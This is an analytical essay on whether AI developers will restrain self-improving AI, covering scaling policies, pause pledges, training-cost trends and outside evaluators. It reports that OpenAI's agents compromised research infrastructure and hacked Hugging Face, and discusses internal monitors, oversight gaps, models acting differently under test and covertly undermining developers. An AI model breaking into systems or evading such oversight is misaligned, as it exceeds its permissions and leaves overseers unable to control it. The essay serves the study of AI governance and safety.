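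People outside the companies have asked for more. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The letter has about 32,000 signatures and the call has more than 106,000. A halt therefore has supporters, but signing a demand is easier than making a promise about one's own laboratory.

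### When would a company's own alarm go off?

Anthropic published the first of the frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Since October 2024, the policy has included a threshold for AI that does AI research. The company explained that such AI could cause advances too rapid and unpredictable for people to evaluate the dangers in time. The wording has changed several times since then.

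| Date of policy | AI that would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Upper level: AI that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective computing power |
| February 2026 | AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
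| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years would fit into one, and it would grow by

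9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic points out that this is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity, because doubling one input to research doesn't necessarily double the results. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the work. If that was faster than the 2018–2024 average, the July threshold is harder to reach than the February one.

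The lower level from March 2025 has no replacement. An AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job should arrive well before one that can replace the whole staff. Once an AI could do the entry-level job, the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promises this, though it may include some of the same analysis in the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months.

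Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop automating research either. It plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for signs of trouble, examine its models for dangerous goals, pursue ambitious security projects, and have at least one outside expert review its findings. These serious precautions would be in place while the AI went on building better AI. Anthropic adds that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

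### Automating the researchers

OpenAI says openly that it wants to automate AI research. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it reported that it had an "automated research intern" by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is supposed to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, which would allow repeated improvements.

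In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and keep the AI aligned, which is an unusual admission for a company with a target date. It gave reasons for continuing, such as the hope that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and cyber defence. But it added that these reasons don't necessarily justify rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. It didn't say what would count as a democratic choice to proceed, or what it would do in March 2028 if no such choice had been made.

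OpenAI's researchers use AI a great deal. In mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas in May the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

None of these figures measures research progress. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since the count began in January 2025, but its researchers also had more computing power. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI warned that the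 tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the main obstacles to faster progress.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic published a single figure eleven days later. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company worked this out from internal work records, including messages on Slack, its office chat system. It rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress:

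- At AL0, AI isn't involved.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it would find the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution and put it into use, all without people.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including about two thirds at AL3 itself. Nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. A person was still approving and assisting, in the Beijing statement's terms. A company could reach 100% on the "leads" measure without exceeding the limit the scientists set.

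The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Even if it were a share of researchers' time and Claude now did that work instantly, projects would take 74% as long as before, assuming everything else took the same time. They would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), which is well short of doubling researchers' productivity, let alone the pace of progress. The true effect could be larger because AI also speeds up some of the work it only collaborates on, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

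Anthropic has seen this kind of limit in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the bottleneck. If the company has AI review the code too, the index will rise, and people will know less about what goes into the next model.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. This doesn't mean the ratings favored Claude, but a model could misjudge thousands of similar tasks in the same way, and outsiders can't reread the Slack messages to check. The line between "close human direction" and supervision is also unclear, since a manager who reads every draft but rarely changes one could count as either. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by a few doubtful cases, though I wouldn't attach much meaning to the difference between 26%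 and, say, 20% or 35%.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included an assessment of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for assessing the overall risk. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Its most important objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's July threshold does cover acceleration without full automation.

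METR had a report to criticise, but *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". CSET's analysts also thought that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. An informal norm would need evidence of such developments, because other developers can't respond to a violation they can't see.

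### How much do people still oversee?

Anthropic released figures on supervision with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it happened, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is at least 21,000 blocked actions, or roughly 700 a day.

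A second system looks for problems afterwards, including ones that develop gradually across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. This arrangement is probably unavoidable, because no company could have staff read everything that 30,000 agents do. But machines then do nearly all the checking, and the human who "supervises" may see the finished work and almost none of the steps.

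About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, so 6% may understate the effort. The figures still give outsiders a rough way to follow the balance between safety and capabilities that Muehlhauser described as a race. It would help to have the same figure every month from every developer.

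### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy in stronger terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if safety measures fell behind.

Williams and Freund show that the promise had an exception from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version had a much wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then try to persuade the American government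 to act. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pledge was unconditional.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the exception into the main text and dropped the pledge. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It listed what it would do regardless of others separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it would not commit to carrying out the second list on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

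Some promises to delay remain, but only for "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. These promises therefore matter most for self-improvement.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
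| Every close competitor can make a strong case for safety | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| It has no clear lead, and a close competitor has weak protections | No promise to delay |

The race argument is about the situation in the last row. Anthropic doesn't list this situation, but none of the promises applies to it.

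The promise about careful competitors applies only if all of them qualify and Anthropic has strong evidence that they do. If there were four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all four would qualify only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A single careless company would release Anthropic from the promise, which makes restraint what Yudkowsky calls a unanimous strategy. If every developer adopted the same policy, they would all be willing to slow down together, but might still all carry on while each waited for evidence about the others.

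OpenAI's safety framework, updated in 2025, similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies' policies create a risk that neither intends, because if one loosens its protections in response to a third developer, the other can cite both as a reason to loosen its own.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. They thought the company was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. The old policy may also have discouraged honesty about the models. If a company must pay for very costly protections or stop work once its AI passes a threshold, it has a reason to find that the AI hasn't passed it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is too high and still proceed, which at least discloses the risk. Anthropic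 also kept all the protections already in place.

But a public promise to pause can do some good even if people doubt it. Breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps new laws, and governments would have learned more about the danger from an actual pause than from a report. Williams and Freund worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would now weaken theirs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

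The timing supports the view that informal promises are fragile. Anthropic ended its pledge after about two and a half years, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It ended the pledge because of what it expected others to do, much as Joliot's team gave up on secrecy because it expected other physicists to publish. A formal promise between companies might have lasted longer, since each would have had the others' word in return.

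### OpenAI's pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July it shut down its model-training service, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to extend its monitoring.

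On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Under its own framework, OpenAI could then run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by another 59.2%.

These restrictions limited valuable work, and no law or agreement seems to have required them. They are the best evidence here that a developer will sometimes slow itself down while its rivals continue. But the stop in July followed an actual break-in, and a company might not react the same way to a forecast of danger.

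OpenAI also reported that as Astra's share of computing power fell, other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI wrote that computing power stays valuable under new controls and "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". That may be fine if the other uses are safety tests or less dangerous models, but it could defeat the purpose of the controls if researchers use the computing time to develop training methods that they later apply to Astra.

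The pause probably did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that makes no progress for two weeks needs about 4% more computing power to catch up. After six months it would need about 73% more. A company can be sincere about safety and accept a two-week pause, but still refuse a six-month one. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop whenever it judges the risk unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself, and it did not set a minimum length for any future pause.

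### Calls for a slowdown that includes rivals

Anthropic has asked for a kind of pause that it won't promise to make alone. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. It also presented public results, including one from a test of whether a model can rerun published research and get the same answers. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

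In the same document, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier development worldwide, in which several laboratories in several countries would take part and be able to check on each other. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's reason for not going first was that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads. This reasoning is consistent with its February policy and also convenient for a company near the front. The test of its sincerity will be whether it accepts an agreement that requires it to give something up. Williams and Freund thought its efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument warranted.

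The subject became much more public in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for government regulation and asking the industry to support a broader slowdown. The essay was not binding, and there was little agreement about what pacing should involve. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected companies to pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

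A company that paces itself is still judging its own safety, and it remains free to speed up if a rival does. Amodei's proposal would avoid this, but it needs either government action, which the government was refusing to take, or competitors who would hold back without it. Anthropic could open itself to outside evaluators on its own, and in mid-September it said again that it would bring them in from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

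## How cheap could building AGI become?

Outside evaluators at Anthropic can inspect only Anthropic, and a slowdown agreed among the leading developers would cover only the few companies that can afford frontier training runs. Both safeguards weaken as AGI gets cheaper to build, because more people can build it elsewhere and a pact among more developers is harder to keep. Estimates of how soon this will happen depend on which cost they use. Some AI costs fall by about 25% a year and others by more than 90%, while the cost of training the most capable models has been rising.

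### Moore's Law of Mad Science

In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

His serious claim, which he had made in 2001, was that computing power can replace understanding in building AI but not in making it safe. Evolution produced human intelligence through an enormous number of variations, without any understanding. A programmer with enough computing power can similarly search for a program that works without knowing why it works. But the search will accept any program that passes the programmer's tests, and that program may also do things nobody tested for.

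He wrote that more computing power doesn't help at all with safety, which seems too strong today. Cheap computing lets a university group train models with deliberate flaws and practise finding them, and Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models. A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend. When computing gets cheaper, a careless builder can put all the savings into making its AI more capable, while a careful one has to put some into safety.

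Nobody derived the law's rate from data. Taken literally, the law would be reassuring, because if destroying the world took an IQ of 160 today, people of average intelligence would be unable to do it for another 90 years (60 points at 18 months each). *open problems in the law of mad science*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the idea seriously but calls it "vague and imprecise". It restates the law as a drop of x points every y years, then asks whether x and y are constant and what they depend on. It tentatively suggests that they depend mostly on economic growth, which would mean that lifting people out of poverty also makes the world easier to destroy. IQ is also an odd measure, since most people who would like to build AGI lack money, chips and data more than intelligence.

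By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were putting more weight on software. They thought cheaper chips would do little to help anyone build AI until somebody had the necessary insight. But they worried that chips would keep improving while researchers looked for the right program, so computing power might be abundant by the time someone found it. If computing power per dollar grows by 30% a year, a ten-year wait lets the same budget run about 14 times as many copies of the program (1.3¹⁰).

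In 2008 the worry about cheap hardware was that it would bring AI sooner, and in 2010 it was that it would make AI's arrival more sudden. These worries can lead to opposite advice. Someone who fears a sudden arrival has a reason to develop the software early, before the hardware accumulates, while someone who fears an early arrival has a reason to hold back.

Developers turned out to need both new ideas and huge amounts of computing power, and there is no large stock of idle chips that the right program could use. But a version of the glut appears whenever somebody finishes training a large model. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as running the model. Suppose a data centre trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. It could then generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 5 million a second, which is enough for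 100,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Even so, whoever trains the first AGI will probably be able to run many copies of it straight away.

### What is getting cheaper?

When people say AI is getting cheaper, they may mean the price of computation, the amount of computation needed for training, the price of using a finished model, or the cost of building the best current model.

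The price of computation falls slowest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reported that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. A more recent Epoch AI figure, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), is 30% growth a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run that is $1 billion today would take 26 years to fall to $1 million if nothing else improved.

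Algorithmic efficiency improves much faster. As it improves, developers need less computation to train a model of the same ability. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60.

The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen quickly, though by less than the price per token. An appendix to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from MIRI, puts the fall in the price per token at about 82-fold a year, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. The appendix also cites work by Hans Gundlach and others, who counted the whole cost of completing a benchmark and found a fall of only 5 to 10 times a year. For example, the newer of two Alibaba models, released seven and a half months after the other, was more capable and took about a tenth as much computation to train.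 But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and used many more tokens.

The cost of training frontier models, by contrast, has risen. According to a 2022 analysis that Pilz and colleagues cite, the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Computation therefore grew about fourfold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.4-fold, so spending must have risen about 2.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

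Spending on single training runs can't keep growing at that rate for long, since a $1 billion run would become a $1 trillion run in under seven years. That growth may already have slowed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter essay, notes that models improved in a recent year without much growth in training computation. Developers can also spend on better data or more experiments, so a slowdown wouldn't mean that being at the frontier has become cheap.

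### Why the efficiency estimates disagree

The lowest of the usual estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They started with an equation for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its size and D is the amount of text it was trained on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, Ho and his co-authors treated a model from a later year as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it really had. They estimated how fast these adjustments grew and found that developers needed about a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same performance. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later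 stages such as training it to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with a score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. In their model, a score C depends on the training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that a company had trained in the same way at different sizes, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The same score therefore needed less computation each year by a factor of

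e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This figure depends heavily on k, and only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate it. The first two imply efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times a year, but the third implies 20. In the model, the less extra computation seems to help, the more of the observed progress must come from efficiency. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

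MIRI's 2025 analysis used a simpler method. For each level of ability, it found the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. The median improvement was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was close to 60-fold, but the rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model at the level with the highest rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, had apparently reached it with much less computation. This was probably because xAI had used a lot of computing power, not because AI training had become ten times more efficient in a week.

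In the comments on MIRI's post, a critic argued that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the results. Removing both reduced the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection, but others still stand. Developers of later models have had more time to train for the tests, and reasoning models save computation during training by using more when they answer. However, the critic also predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year on the same measure, so the two sides disagreed less than it first seemed.

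These estimates differ most in what they measure. MIRI's figure is for catching up with an ability someone has already reached, and followers have help that the leader didn't. They know the ability is possible, can often read about how the leader achieved it, and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities for 3% of the computation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how much computation an ability takes without this help.

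How much algorithms seem to have contributed to progress depends partly on the ability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes this point about image recognition. Early programs could have reached an easy target with a little more computing power, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. But early programs might have needed an absurd amount of computing power to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

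The newsletter essay's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate comes from someone who worked on some of the earlier ones and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Such a wide range makes planning hard, but it rules out the view that training costs fall only as fast as chips improve.

### From $1 billion to $1 million

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model with some dangerous ability. If training gets r times cheaper each year, the cost reaches $1 million after

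ln(1000) / ln(r) years

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Years from $1 billion to $100 million | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Large companies and governments can afford a training run that costs $1 billion. At $1 million, small start-ups, university departments and organised criminals could afford one too. If algorithms get 3 times more efficient each year, the cost falls from $1 billion to $1 million in 6.3 years. If computing power per dollar also grows by 30% a year, the combined gain is 3.9 times a year and the same fall takes 5.1 years.

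The cost of training GPT-2 is a real case to compare with these rates. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the training in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy's small open-source project nanochat beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests for about $73, after three hours on eight rented chips. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

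Pilz and colleagues give two older examples. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. At the rates in these three cases, a cost of $1 billion would fall to $1 million in five to seven and a half years.

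All three include cheaper hardware, so the underlying gains in efficiency were smaller still. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blogger who admits to having no experience of training language models suggests how the 600-fold fall for GPT-2 might break down:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from making better use of the chips
- 8 times from better training data

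Excluding hardware, the remaining gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. The breakdown is a guess, but if it is roughly right, good data contributed more than any new algorithm, and some of the savings can't continue indefinitely because chip utilization can't exceed 100%.

These slow cases don't refute the fast estimates. GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards, and few people had a commercial reason to make it cheaper. Alibaba's two models fit a much higher rate, since a tenfold fall in seven and a half months is about 40-fold a year. Costs could also fall faster than they have in the past if AI takes over more of the research. METR (2026) lists some early examples, including an AI system that found ways to speed up nanochat's training, though it treats them as anecdotes.

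### What a cheap training run leaves out

Some efficiency gains appear only when the model is large. Before 2017 most language models used a design called an LSTM, which the transformer has since replaced. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but that extrapolates far beyond the experiments, none of which went past 10¹⁸.

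If the extrapolation is roughly right, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas in ever larger models. Efficiency would then improve more slowly if developers stopped training larger models, and a hobbyist would benefit little from that progress. A group with $1 million would benefit more. At $3 per chip-hour, the rate for nanochat's training, it could rent about 330,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 5 × 10²³ operations if the chips run at a typical 40% of their maximum speed. That is above the scale at which the transformer's advantage would be 20,000-fold.

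The final training run is only part of what a developer pays for. A developer also has to pay for large experiments because, according to a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, many improvements that look good in small models fail in large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A hundred researchers at $500,000 a year each would add another $50 million a year.

By comparison, training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in MIRI's post. By the arithmetic used above for $1 million, that would cost about $8 million. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for an earlier model at about $5.6 million, and said this excluded its previous research and experiments. A rival that saw only the $5.6 million figure would badly underestimate the cost of starting from scratch.

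But a follower can read the leaders' papers, use public code and train on the answers of better models. Many of nanochat's improvements, for example, came from another public project, in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. Followers also mostly avoid paying for the failed experiments that the first developer to reach AGI has to run. So the cost of building AGI probably falls much faster for followers than for the first developer.

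### Leaders get the new abilities first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including those with the most to spend, can train a better model for the same money. Cheaper training therefore lets small developers do what large ones could do some time earlier, but it doesn't let them overtake the large ones.

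Suppose three groups can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on a training run, and the cost of training falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that would cost $3 billion today comes within reach of the richest group after one year, the middle group after 5.2 years and the poorest after 9.4 years. By the time the middle group can afford it, the richest can train a model that would cost $300 billion today.

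In this example, each group is always 4.2 years behind one with a hundred times its budget (ln 100 / ln 3). If training got 16 times cheaper each year, the delay would be only 1.7 years. Faster efficiency gains help both groups, but they leave less time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a large company's model and when it appears in many others. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use this time. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities and share their findings, so that people could prepare before those abilities became widespread.

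A leader's advantage protects people from some dangers more than others. A better model could find the flaws in a computer system before someone exploits them with a weaker one. Biology may be different, because designing a pathogen could be much easier than protecting billions of people from it. If a weaker model can help someone cause a pandemic, it can still do so however far ahead the leader gets.

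Pilz and colleagues also discuss how leaders can widen the gap by spending more or keeping their discoveries secret. Leaders can also close it at once by publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. People who download the weights pay only to run the model, not to train it. Publication is irreversible, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

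Developers of open-weight models have sometimes matched the leaders within months. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. In MIRI's data, the first model to score above 65 on a widely used index of ability appeared on 9 July 2025. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed the same score on 29 September, less than three months later. The true delay may have been longer, because the data leave out models without a good estimate of training computation. Followers can also train for existing tests, so an open model may match a leader's score without being as useful.

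The leading companies aren't far ahead of each other either. Ho and colleagues found that in late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best.

A delay of a few months is much shorter than the 4.2 years in the example with three groups. The companies that publish weights have money and can learn from the leaders' models, so their choices may affect how quickly dangerous abilities spread more than training costs do. If every company stopped publishing weights, a small group would have to train its own model or steal one, and the years in the cost table would apply again.

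### The first AGI or the cheap copies?

Cheap copies are a danger only if the first AGI leaves people alive and free to build more. In Yudkowsky's hard scenario it doesn't, because the first AI past the threshold either kills everyone or stops anyone from building another. The danger then depends on how many groups can afford to be first. The rates of 16 to 60 times a year are of little use here, since nobody can catch up with a system that doesn't exist yet. The slower rates of 3 and 6 are a better guide. If AGI would cost $100 billion with today's methods, the cost would fall to $10 billion in about two years at r = 3, or 16 months at r = 6. Only rich companies and governments could pay that, and most of them are already trying to build AGI.

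This counts against one part of the race argument, Yudkowsky's 2001 worry that cheap computing would eventually let a lone hacker build AI. If the first AGI determines the outcome, the lone hacker will almost certainly be too late, and the careful developer's rivals are a few large organisations that governments can identify. Cheaper training matters more to who builds the first AGI if those organisations all hold back for years, or if building it takes an insight that makes large training runs unnecessary.

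If AI improves more gradually, the cheap copies could be the greater danger. The first AGI might come from a company with good security and a large safety team, and still be followed by thousands of systems from people with neither. If costs fall by a factor of 16 each year, work that costs a company $1 billion in January 2027 would cost $1 million by the middle of 2029. Yudkowsky's card game is a better analogy for this situation than a race. Building a safe AI first would help only if people could use it to protect themselves from the later ones.

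The expensive system has to come first in either case, and it would make the copies cheaper by giving followers something to learn from. A halt to frontier training would therefore delay the copies as well as the original. The time gained would depend on what research continued. Suppose a halt begins when AGI would cost $1 billion to train. If public work on smaller models still cut the cost of training to a third each year, a group with $1 million could build AGI after about six years, and any legal limit on computation would have to keep falling to stop it. If only chips improved, at 30% a year, the group would need 26 years.

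## What could restrain self-improving AI better than an informal norm?

A legal limit on computation needs someone to set it, monitor compliance and enforce it, and an informal norm has nobody to do these jobs. The stronger alternatives range from outsiders inspecting companies and publishing what they find to governments threatening to wreck each other's data centres. All of them depend on detecting violations in time, which gets harder as AI gets cheaper to build.

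### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use could also try to corrupt its successor, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. These gaps matter a great deal for self-improvement because a company never has to release the AI that builds its next AI.

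Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

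METR may now be able to check claims that outsiders have had to take on trust, such as the share of research that Claude leads. But Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits. If AI researchers came up with a much more efficient design, METR might see the results without being able to examine the cause. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information, including details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but these are also the details people most need to measure self-improvement.

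OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choices but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and its work includes testing whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

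The companies also choose who evaluates them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for an evaluation, and it already runs a joint business group with the consulting firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

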